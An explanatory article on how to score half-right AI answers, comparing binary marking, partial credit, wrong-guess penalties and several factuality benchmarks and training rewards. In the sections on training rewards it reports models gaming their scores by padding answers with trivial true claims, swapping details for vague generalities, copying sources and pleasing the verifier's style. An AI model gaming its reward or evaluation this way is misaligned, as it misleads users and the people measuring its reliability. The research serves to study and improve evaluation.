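# How to score half-right AI answers, and what right-or-wrong metrics miss about reliability

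## Half-right answers and the ways to score them

A half-right (or partially correct) output is an AI output in which some checkable parts are true and others are false or missing. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce such outputs in many kinds of work. A model may give a real paper the wrong year, write a program that passes most but not all of its tests, or cite a real court case for a rule the court never laid down. Anyone measuring a model's reliability has to decide how to score these outputs, and researchers disagree. Some give them no credit, some give them partial credit, and some object to putting them on a single scale at all. The choice matters because developers train models to raise these scores and buyers use them to compare models.

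References make the problem easy to see because a reader can check every part of one against a library record. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 faulty references from 53 of those papers and note what is wrong with each. They infer that language models caused the mistakes because they consider the pattern rare in human writing.

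One of the 100 references is to a paper called "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning". It lists the authors as Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett, and the venue as EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference. The paper is real (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2024), but the reference omits two of its five authors, Kaj Bostrom and Swarat Chaudhuri, and adds Richardson, who had no part in it. The venue and year are also wrong, as the official record gives ICLR 2024. A reader can still find the paper in seconds by searching for its title.

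Another of the 100 credits nine power engineers, from Mario Paolone to Costas Vournas, with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, 2020. The nine did publish together that year, but their paper, *Fundamentals of Power Systems Modelling in the Presence of Converter-Interfaced Generation* (Paolone, Gaunt and colleagues, 2020), is a survey in *Electric Power Systems Research*. The title in the reference is a fabrication, meaning content that corresponds to nothing real, and the journal is a substitution, meaning real content that belongs to other papers. A determined reader could find the survey by searching for the nine names, but would then have to guess whether the citing authors meant it.

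### Scoring the two references by hand

The table covers four fields of each reference (authors, title, venue and year). A field gets a 1 only if it matches the published record in full. The table also shows how both references score under three simple rules.

| | MuSR reference | Paolone reference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0 (three of the five, plus an outsider) | 1 (all nine) |
| Title | 1 | 0 (no such paper) |
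| Venue | 0 (EMNLP for ICLR) | 0 (wrong journal) |
| Year | 0 (2023 for 2024) | 1 (2020) |
| **Exact match: every field right** | 0 | 0 |
| **The title exists** | 1 | 0 |
| **Share of the four fields right** | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Exact match treats the two references as equally bad. The title rule scores the one that leads to a real paper above the one that leads nowhere, as most readers would want. The share of correct fields reverses that order, giving the reference that leads nowhere twice the score of the other.

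The share rule gives all four fields equal weight, but when someone is trying to find a paper, the title helps most and the year helps little. If the title has weight *w* and the other three fields split the rest evenly, the MuSR reference scores *w* and the Paolone reference scores 2(1 − *w*)/3. MuSR therefore scores higher only when *w* is above 0.4. The share rule sets *w* at 0.25, so it ranks Paolone higher.

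Small decisions about matching also change the scores. Sprague (2023) posted MuSR as a preprint on 24 October 2023, so a grader who accepts the preprint's date would mark the year right, and the two references would tie at 0.50. A grader who also gives partial marks for authors could count the names the two lists share (three) as a fraction of all the names on either list (six), which raises MuSR to 0.625, above the Paolone reference. Counting volume, issue and page numbers too, all of them wrong in the Paolone reference, lowers that reference's score to two fields out of seven, or 0.29. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), a comparison of conference proceedings from 2021 and 2025, by contrast checked only titles and authors. On those two fields, with strict matching, each reference scores 0.50, and the wrong venues don't affect the score.

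A figure such as "71% of fields correct" therefore means little until its publisher lists the fields and says what counted as a match.

### Unit, grades and adding up

Scoring a half-right answer requires three choices: which unit to mark, which marks a unit can receive, and how to add up the marks. The unit can be a field, a claim or the whole answer. A claim is a single statement that a grader can check separately. The grader is the person or model that gives the marks, and researchers call a model in this role a judge.

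The three rules in the table all start from the same four field marks and part ways only when they add them up. Exact match multiplies the marks, so one 0 sinks the whole reference. The title rule puts all the weight on one field. The share rule takes the average. Exact match is a case of binary scoring, which marks a whole output either right (1) or wrong (0), and the share rule is a case of partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the share of parts that are right. (In program verification "partial correctness" means something else: a program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it finishes, with no promise that it will finish.)

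Grades need to be defined as carefully as fields. Shmatko and colleagues grade references as real, flawed or hallucinated. "Flawed" covers misspellings, dead links and other slips that a person might plausibly make. They treat dropped or added authors as one sign of a hallucinated reference, which is why MuSR is on the list, yet one of their own examples of a flawed reference is also missing an author. Choosing between the two grades requires judging who probably made the mistake, and two graders could easily disagree. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, later sorted the same 100 references by type of error and put MuSR and Paolone in the same category, for references that blend real and false details. Neither scheme shows whether a reader could still use the reference.

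### False claims and flawed answers

Longer outputs can be scored by claim or by whole response. For example, a model might write biographies that each contain dozens of checkable claims. Its claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that are false, and its response-level error rate is the share of biographies that contain at least one false claim. Both are legitimate measures of the same text, but they can differ greatly.

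If errors strike independently, a short formula links them. Write *e* for the claim-level error rate and *n* for the number of claims in an answer. Each claim is right with probability 1 − *e*, and the answer is free of error only if all *n* claims are right, so

P(no error) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* = 2%, an answer of 10 claims is free of error 82% of the time, and an answer of 50 claims only 36% of the time. A developer could truthfully advertise such a model as 98% accurate even though 64% of its 50-claim answers contain an error. To get 90% of 50-claim answers entirely right, the claim-level error rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, a tenth of its original value. Response-level scoring therefore penalizes models that write longer answers, even when each claim is as reliable as a terser model's.

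The formula's 64% depends on the strong assumption that errors are independent. If 100 answers contain 50 claims each, and 100 of the 5,000 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 2% regardless of how the errors are distributed. But the response-level rate can be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors are in two answers, to 100%, if each answer has one.

Real errors bunch together. GPTZero's 100 references came from 53 of the 4,841 papers, and one paper contained 13 of them. If they had been spread at random, about 99 papers would have contained at least one (assuming reference lists of roughly equal length). Much of the bunching must come from differences in how heavily the writers relied on AI, so it is weak evidence about how errors cluster within one model's answers. It is still a good reason to measure both rates rather than calculate one from the other.

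### TruthfulQA and the two-way mark

A binary truthfulness metric marks each answer true or false and reports the percentage that are true. The best-known example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which uses 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to a person who cracks their knuckles a lot. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

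TruthfulQA's graders chose among 13 labels, each with a score the researchers had fixed beforehand, such as 1.0 for a true fact, 0.9 for "mostly true", 0.1 for "mixed true/false" and 0 for false. The researchers then converted the scores to true or false, counting 0.5 or above as true. Their example of a mixed answer says that Deep Blue was the first AI to beat a Go professional and that it defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov that year, at chess, but the answer scores 0.1 and so counts as false. TruthfulQA was therefore severe on half-right answers even before the conversion, and it used the midpoint of 0.5 for answers that were subjective or had no truth value.

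Lin and colleagues gave a practical reason for the cutoff. Graders sometimes disagree over whether an answer is true, mostly true or true with a qualification, but all three count as true, so the disagreement doesn't affect the result. The cutoff also hides differences between models. GPT-3 with a prompt that urged care and a far smaller model called UnifiedQA both scored 58% true, but their average scores on the graded scale were 0.586 and 0.408. For UnifiedQA's average to be that low, the answers that counted as true can have averaged no more than about 0.70. No label has a score between 0.5 and 0.8, so at least about a third of those answers must have scored exactly 0.5, with replies like a bare "No" to a question that began with "Why".

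TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by answering every question with "No comment". The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately. GPT-3's score falls from 58% for truthful answers to 21% for answers that are both truthful and informative, while the human's falls only from 94% to 87%. Later benchmarks handle abstention (declining to answer) differently. SimpleQA, for example, gives unattempted questions their own grade.

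TruthfulQA is still widely used, but *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that 36.9% of its stored answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date by July 2025. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues responded with a two-option version, and in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* they judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably already close to human level.

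Surface features also help reveal the true answers in the two-option version of TruthfulQA. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for chance. According to the paper's project page, the main reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The team has released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 question pairs, on which this method barely works. A high score on the uncleaned version is weak evidence that a model is truthful. TruthfulQA is of more lasting interest as a record of why careful researchers who had a 13-label scale chose to report a two-way score.

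### Five views

Defenders of right-or-wrong marking would give both NeurIPS references 0, because a reference with any false part needs redoing and because graders have less to argue about when there are only two marks. Those who favour penalties for wrong guesses point out that the model could have left the reference out, so they score a false reference lower than a missing one. Supporters of partial credit object that a 0 for MuSR ignores the correct title, the one part the reader needed, and they want the score to rise with the share of parts that are right. Other researchers would report counts of each type of error, such as invented titles and wrong venues, instead of a total score. Advocates of harm weighting would keep a total but weight each error by its severity, so that Paolone's invented title would lower the score far more than MuSR's wrong year.

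## The case for marking each answer right or wrong

Some outputs work only when every part is right. A digital object identifier, the string of characters that links to a paper, fails if one character is wrong. A proof with one invalid step doesn't establish its theorem. A prescription can have the right drug, route, unit and schedule but the wrong amount, such as 10 mg instead of 1.0 mg, which is ten times the intended dose. A grader who averages those five fields would still score it 0.8.

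The argument also applies to many outputs that keep some value when partly wrong, because the reader seldom knows which part is wrong. Someone who receives a summary with one false claim among 20 has to check all 20 to find it. A binary mark records whether the summary was safe to use as it stood. Binary marks are also easy to interpret. If 30% of a model's answers contain an error, a user can expect to repair about three in ten. An average partial score of 0.7 doesn't show how many answers need repair, because the errors could be concentrated in a few answers or spread over many.

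Partial credit is also easier to game. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims and 4 are false, for a claim-level error rate of 40%. Adding 10 true but trivial statements halves the rate to 20% without correcting any of the errors. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls this "Redundancy-Induced Dilution". Under binary scoring, padding can't make up for an error, and each added claim is another chance to score 0. Vagueness is harder to stop, because "born in the nineteenth century" is a safer claim than "born in 1843" under either rule.

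### Credit only for the complete set

Some test designers choose all-or-nothing marking deliberately. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety report on its models, includes 350 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and both new models exceeded it.

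Guessing rarely earns the mark in this format. Someone who flips a coin for each statement gets a four-statement question fully right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. If each statement were marked separately, the same guesser would average 50%. But the format also makes solid knowledge look poor. On a six-statement question, a person who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently, earns the mark only about 23% of the time, close to the experts' average. The score is good for comparing models with experts on the same questions, but a poor guide to how much either of them knows.

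In OpenAI's HealthBench, graders award points for each checklist item an answer satisfies, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The deduction is 1.47 points on the version for clinicians, where it lowers the score of one new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 56.6 to 54.0.

### An all-or-nothing reward in training

The most detailed experimental case for binary marks comes from model training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. An update then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a rule they call binary retrieval-augmented reward.

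The researchers took their training prompts from real conversations with chatbots and stored up to ten web pages for each. When the model answered, a search routine retrieved the eight most relevant passages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with them. The reward was 1 if Qwen3-32B found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Leaving something out or making a claim that the passages didn't mention did not lower the reward, and "I don't know" received a 1. A separate KL penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour discouraged the model from refusing everything to get easy rewards.

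Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, and compared the binary reward with four alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the most factual of eight sample answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer the more factual answer in a pair. The other two used reinforcement learning with a graded reward, either a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10 or VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and scores it by the share that retrieved evidence supports.

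In the table, "false claims" is the share of claims in long answers that are false, averaged over biographies and descriptions of other real-world entities. "Wrong answers" is the share of short questions the model got wrong when it was allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval is a win rate in open-ended chat, as judged by a model. It is the only column where higher is better.

| Training | 8B: false claims (%) | 8B: wrong answers (%) | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: false claims (%) | 4B: wrong answers (%) | 4B: AlpacaEval |
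|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| **Binary reward** | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

(The paper's introduction quotes a fall from 76.2% to 45.8% for the 8B model, but that is for biographies alone.)

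On the 8B model, VeriScore did nearly as well as the binary reward at removing false claims from long answers. The binary reward had a clearer lead on short answers, where it cut the share that were wrong from 60.6% to 27.6%, and on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by only 1.4% of its original value, compared with 22.8% for VeriScore.

Much of the short-answer gain came from abstention. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, the 8B model's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, and it now declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. It had not lost the knowledge, because it scored as well as before when it was made to guess. Conventional right-or-wrong marking gives "I don't know" a 0, but Chen and colleagues gave it a 1. The short-answer result therefore supports rewarding abstention at least as much as it supports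 binary marks.

### How the models exploited partial credit

Chen and colleagues' case studies suggest why VeriScore hurt chat quality. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing informative details with indisputable generalities. When asked for guidance, the model trained on VeriScore gave a general answer, while the one trained on the binary reward gave a structured, detailed one.

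The two rewards differ in more than their scales, though. VeriScore treats a claim as false when the search finds no support for it, which punishes true but obscure details. The binary rule punishes only contradictions. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues tried three hybrids on the way from one reward to the other:

- A VeriScore cut off at 0.5, so that answers above the line earned 1 and the rest 0, still lowered chat quality. This is a weak test of all-or-nothing marking, since an answer can pass with nearly half its claims unsupported.
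- A reward for the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict removed the penalty for obscure details. The model responded with true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier led the model to cater to the verifier's taste in style. The instructions defined the scale as confidence that the answer contained no error, so this was not partial credit in the usual sense.

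The second hybrid is the best evidence against partial credit, because it is as lenient as the binary reward and the model still padded its answers. The binary reward resisted padding on its own, but it needed a strong enough KL penalty to keep answers informative. When the penalty was weak, the model wrote very short answers that gave the verifier little to contradict. Tripling the penalty stopped this.

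### What later experiments found

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) supports the complaint about partial credit better than it supports the binary remedy. The paper rebuilt five training methods, but not the binary reward. One of the five rewards supported claims much as VeriScore does, and its reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant "filler" claims in a biography. Filtering out such claims lowered measured precision (the share of claims with support) by 4 to 15 percentage points across the methods that wrote long answers. Even so, the method with this loophole was not especially prone to filler, which appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the low end of a range that ran to about 46% for the others.

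*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a more drastic case, in which a reward for staying faithful to source documents led Qwen3.5-9B to copy sentences from them. The copied share rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

The size of the binary reward's advantage is in dispute. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with each reward in *Only Say What You Know* and found almost no difference. Precision was higher with VeriScore on three models and with the binary reward on two, never by more than 2.4 points. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 60.3% with VeriScore and to 62.7% with the binary reward. On biographies, where Chen and colleagues had seen their largest long-form gain, the model's precision fell slightly with the binary reward, from 30.7% to 29.6%.

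Luo and colleagues' version of VeriScore also rewarded detail and relevance, which may explain why it stayed competitive but can't explain why the binary reward achieved so little. Both teams were promoting their own methods, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The large advantage is best treated as one team's result for now.

A stricter binary rule has clearer drawbacks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a reward of 1 only if an answer contained no unsupported or contradicted sentence. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were fully supported in this sense rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. But the answers covered less of what the questions called for (the coverage score fell from 0.459 to 0.334), and the model's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. A blend that gave half the reward for full support and most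 of the rest for coverage raised the share of fully supported answers only to 27.3%, but it improved both coverage and the creative writing win rate. Chen and colleagues' rule penalized an unsupported sentence only if a passage contradicted it, which may partly explain why their model kept its chat quality.

Binary rewards can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training fact-checking models, points out that the update depends on differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If all of them score 0, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chen and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt. If only 2% of a model's answers were free of error, all eight would score 0 about 85% of the time (0.98^8). Partial credit would still distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with ten.

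### A training signal is not a reliability report

Even if binary rewards train models better, binary scores may not describe them better. A reward only has to push a model in the right direction, but readers of a report need to know how often the model is wrong and by how much. For long answers, Chen and colleagues themselves measured success by the claim-level error rate rather than by their own binary rule.

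After training, the 8B model's average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. This is a large improvement, but the binary rule gives a biography 0 whether it has 5 false claims or 21.

Wang and colleagues saw this floor effect when they asked models to write biographies from memory. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B only to avoid unsupported sentences, and it made about 8 factual statements per biography. They trained another only for coverage, and it made about 29. Fewer than 1% of either version's biographies were fully supported, so the two versions got nearly the same score when each whole answer was marked right or wrong.

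In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) also trained with coarse labels and evaluated with finer scores. Each response in their training data had a single label, factual or not. For the evaluation, a judge scored answers from 0 to 10, and the team counted those below 5 as hallucinated. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. This shows that a yes-or-no label can be enough to train on, but the team didn't compare it with a graded one.

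Defenders of binary scoring fairly point out that, because developers train models to raise published scores, models can learn to lower their claim-level error rate by padding answers with true claims. But padding can't reduce the number of false claims in an answer, so publishing that number next to the rate removes most of the benefit of padding. OpenAI already reports both claim-level and response-level error rates. Marking the whole answer right or wrong is enough for a dose or an identifier, but a biography also needs a count of its false claims.

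## The case for penalising wrong guesses

Chen and colleagues gave "I don't know" full marks in training, but most published tests give it none. These tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, so an abstention and an error both score 0. A model therefore gets a higher expected score by guessing than by abstaining, however small its chance of being right. For example, if it has a 10% chance of getting a date right, its expected score is 0.1 if it answers and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know.

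*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the incentive to guess helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a test that rewards guessing produces models that guess.

One of their examples uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from 2024. A judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of answers right compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

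The SimpleQA paper suggested subtracting points for wrong answers, but developers often quote only the test's accuracy score. Most other tests don't record abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's judges rate replies to real user requests out of 10. They are told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a confident mistake may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

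Models will still need to abstain from some questions even with better training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model that has only learned to predict the next word, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. This explains invented references poorly, because most published papers are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse at storing titles than a database. Later training and web search can reduce both kinds of error, but some answers will always be impossible to find.

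### How sure a model should be before it answers

The proposed remedy is an old one from school exams. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*, where *L* is the penalty. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

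The threshold *t* is how sure a model needs to be before an answer is worth giving. The last column of the table shows the expected score of a model that answers when it is 80% sure.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score at 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 9, the model should keep quiet, even though it would be right four times out of five.

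A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, the model should again answer only when it is more than *t* sure. Chen and colleagues' training reward is the extreme case of *t* = 1, in which an answer can never score higher than an abstention, a result that no finite penalty for wrong answers can produce.

The hard part is choosing the penalty, *L*, because some wrong answers do much more harm than others. An invented expansion of an acronym does little damage, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes: a correct answer is best, then no answer, then a wrong one. Any positive value of *L* fits that ranking, from one that would barely discourage guessing to one that would make a model decline all but the safest questions.

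### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself, instead of trying to find the right penalty for every question. For example, a question might include the rule that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. If there were no penalty, the model would be told to give its best guess. A test can then measure whether a model adjusts to the penalty, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

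The experiment tested this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method of reducing errors. Each model answers the question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without this check and then with it. "Unstated" means the question didn't mention the scoring rule.

| Model | Unstated, *L* = 0 | Unstated, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
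|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

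The check already raises scores in the second column, where a penalty applies but the model isn't told about it, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Telling models the rule helps further. All four scored higher at *L* = 1 when told the rule, even without the check. Telling them also gives a fairer measure of their knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question told it to guess, so it had been leaving out answers that it could often get right.

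The third column is weaker evidence. In that condition the instructions say to guess, so abstaining makes no sense, and the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in this column don't show that abstaining when answers disagree would raise scores on a test without penalties.

Stating the penalty also did not make the models good at judging their own knowledge. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9 all four had negative average scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

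Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Someone who asks about a drug dose expects more caution than someone who asks for a pub-quiz answer, and a useful model has to work that out unaided. Open rubrics test whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but not whether it can choose a sensible one itself.

### A public leaderboard with a penalty

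Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, included a penalty for wrong answers in a large public test in November 2025. The test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

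A judge model gives each answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

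index = 100(*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The index uses a penalty of *L* = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a correct one.

In both formulas, *p* and *a* appear only as part of a sum, so a partially correct answer scores the same as no answer. A model with 40 correct answers, 10 partially correct, 30 incorrect and 20 unattempted has an index of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If it had said "I don't know" instead of giving the 10 partially correct answers, its index, hallucination rate and accuracy would all be the same.

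Jackson and colleagues give this grade only to answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. They mark an answer incorrect if it contradicts the stored answer, even if it is partly right. The MuSR reference, which has a real title but the wrong authors, would therefore lose a point and score lower than a blank answer.

Even the narrow grade is hard to apply consistently. Under the judge's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the stored answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the stored answer is 28. The answer "1.5" is incorrect for the software version "1.5.0", even though the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". Similar near misses can therefore score 1, 0 or −1.

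### Results at launch and now

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index: Claude 4.1 Opus (the highest, at 4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence a model needs for answering to be worthwhile from 50% to 33%. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

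GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so its index was also below zero.

Scores have since risen sharply. The company revised the test in October 2026, cutting it to 3,000 questions and renaming the index "Net Score". Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The old and new scores aren't directly comparable, but the revision can't explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models score an average of 2 points lower on the new version. Claude Fable 5.1 has the leaderboard's highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the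 lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now rank first and second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

In its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. This combination can lower a model's score when the model learns more. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 67% (20 of the 30 it didn't get right). If it then learns the answers to the 10 it declined, it has 80 right and 20 wrong, and its hallucination rate rises to 100% because every answer that isn't correct is now an error. Its contribution to the overall ranking falls from 8.7 points to 8.0, while its net score,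 the better guide here, rises from 50 to 60.

### Where half-right answers fit

The case for a penalty is strongest for questions with one short answer, where a reply is right, wrong or missing. Kalai and colleagues say they "side-step" the problem of responses with several vague claims. Their theory counts any text that contains a falsehood as an error, and their no-penalty rubric gives credit only to "fully correct answers".

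A small extension of the formula shows what this leaves undecided. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from neither paper. Let a half-right answer earn a credit of λ (lambda), somewhere between 0 and 1. The model should then answer when

P(right) + λP(half-right) − *L*P(wrong) > 0.

Suppose the probabilities of a right, half-right and wrong answer are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and *L* = 1. If λ = 0, as for a partially correct answer in AA-Omniscience, the expected score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the model should abstain. If λ = 0.5, the expected score is 0.3 + 0.15 − 0.4 = 0.05, and it should answer. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the decision depends only on the credit for a half-right answer, with the break-even point at λ = 1/3.

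Solving for P(right) gives the new threshold:

P(right) > [*L* − (*L* + λ)P(half-right)]/(1 + *L*).

When half-right answers are impossible, this threshold equals the old one, *t*. In the example, the new threshold is 0.35 with λ = 0 and 0.275 with λ = 0.5, and the model's 0.3 lies between the two. Credit for half-right answers matters most in such close cases. With *L* = 3, the model should abstain even if a half-right answer earned full marks, because the expected score would be 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

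The formula still assumes that the model must give the whole answer or nothing, but it could leave out the parts it is unsure of. Say a model is 95% sure of a paper's title, 80% sure of the authors, 70% sure of the year and 40% sure of the venue. If the errors are independent, the whole reference has only a 21% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong reference and no credit for an incomplete one, the model should withhold everything, including the title. If each field is scored separately with the same penalty, the model should give the title, authors and year and leave the venue blank.

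## The case for crediting the parts that are right

A bibliographic reference is already divided into fields, so a grader can mark the title without first deciding where it ends. Ordinary prose isn't divided this way, so to give a biography partial credit, a grader has to break it into a list of claims, and most disputes about partial credit are about that list.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most later work builds on. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and scored each biography in four steps:

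1. Split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. A model drafted the list and human annotators corrected it.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in a trusted source, in this case English Wikipedia.
3. Label each claim as supported or not supported. Annotators could also label a claim irrelevant, which earned no credit.
4. Divide the number of supported claims, *S*, by the total number of claims, *T*.

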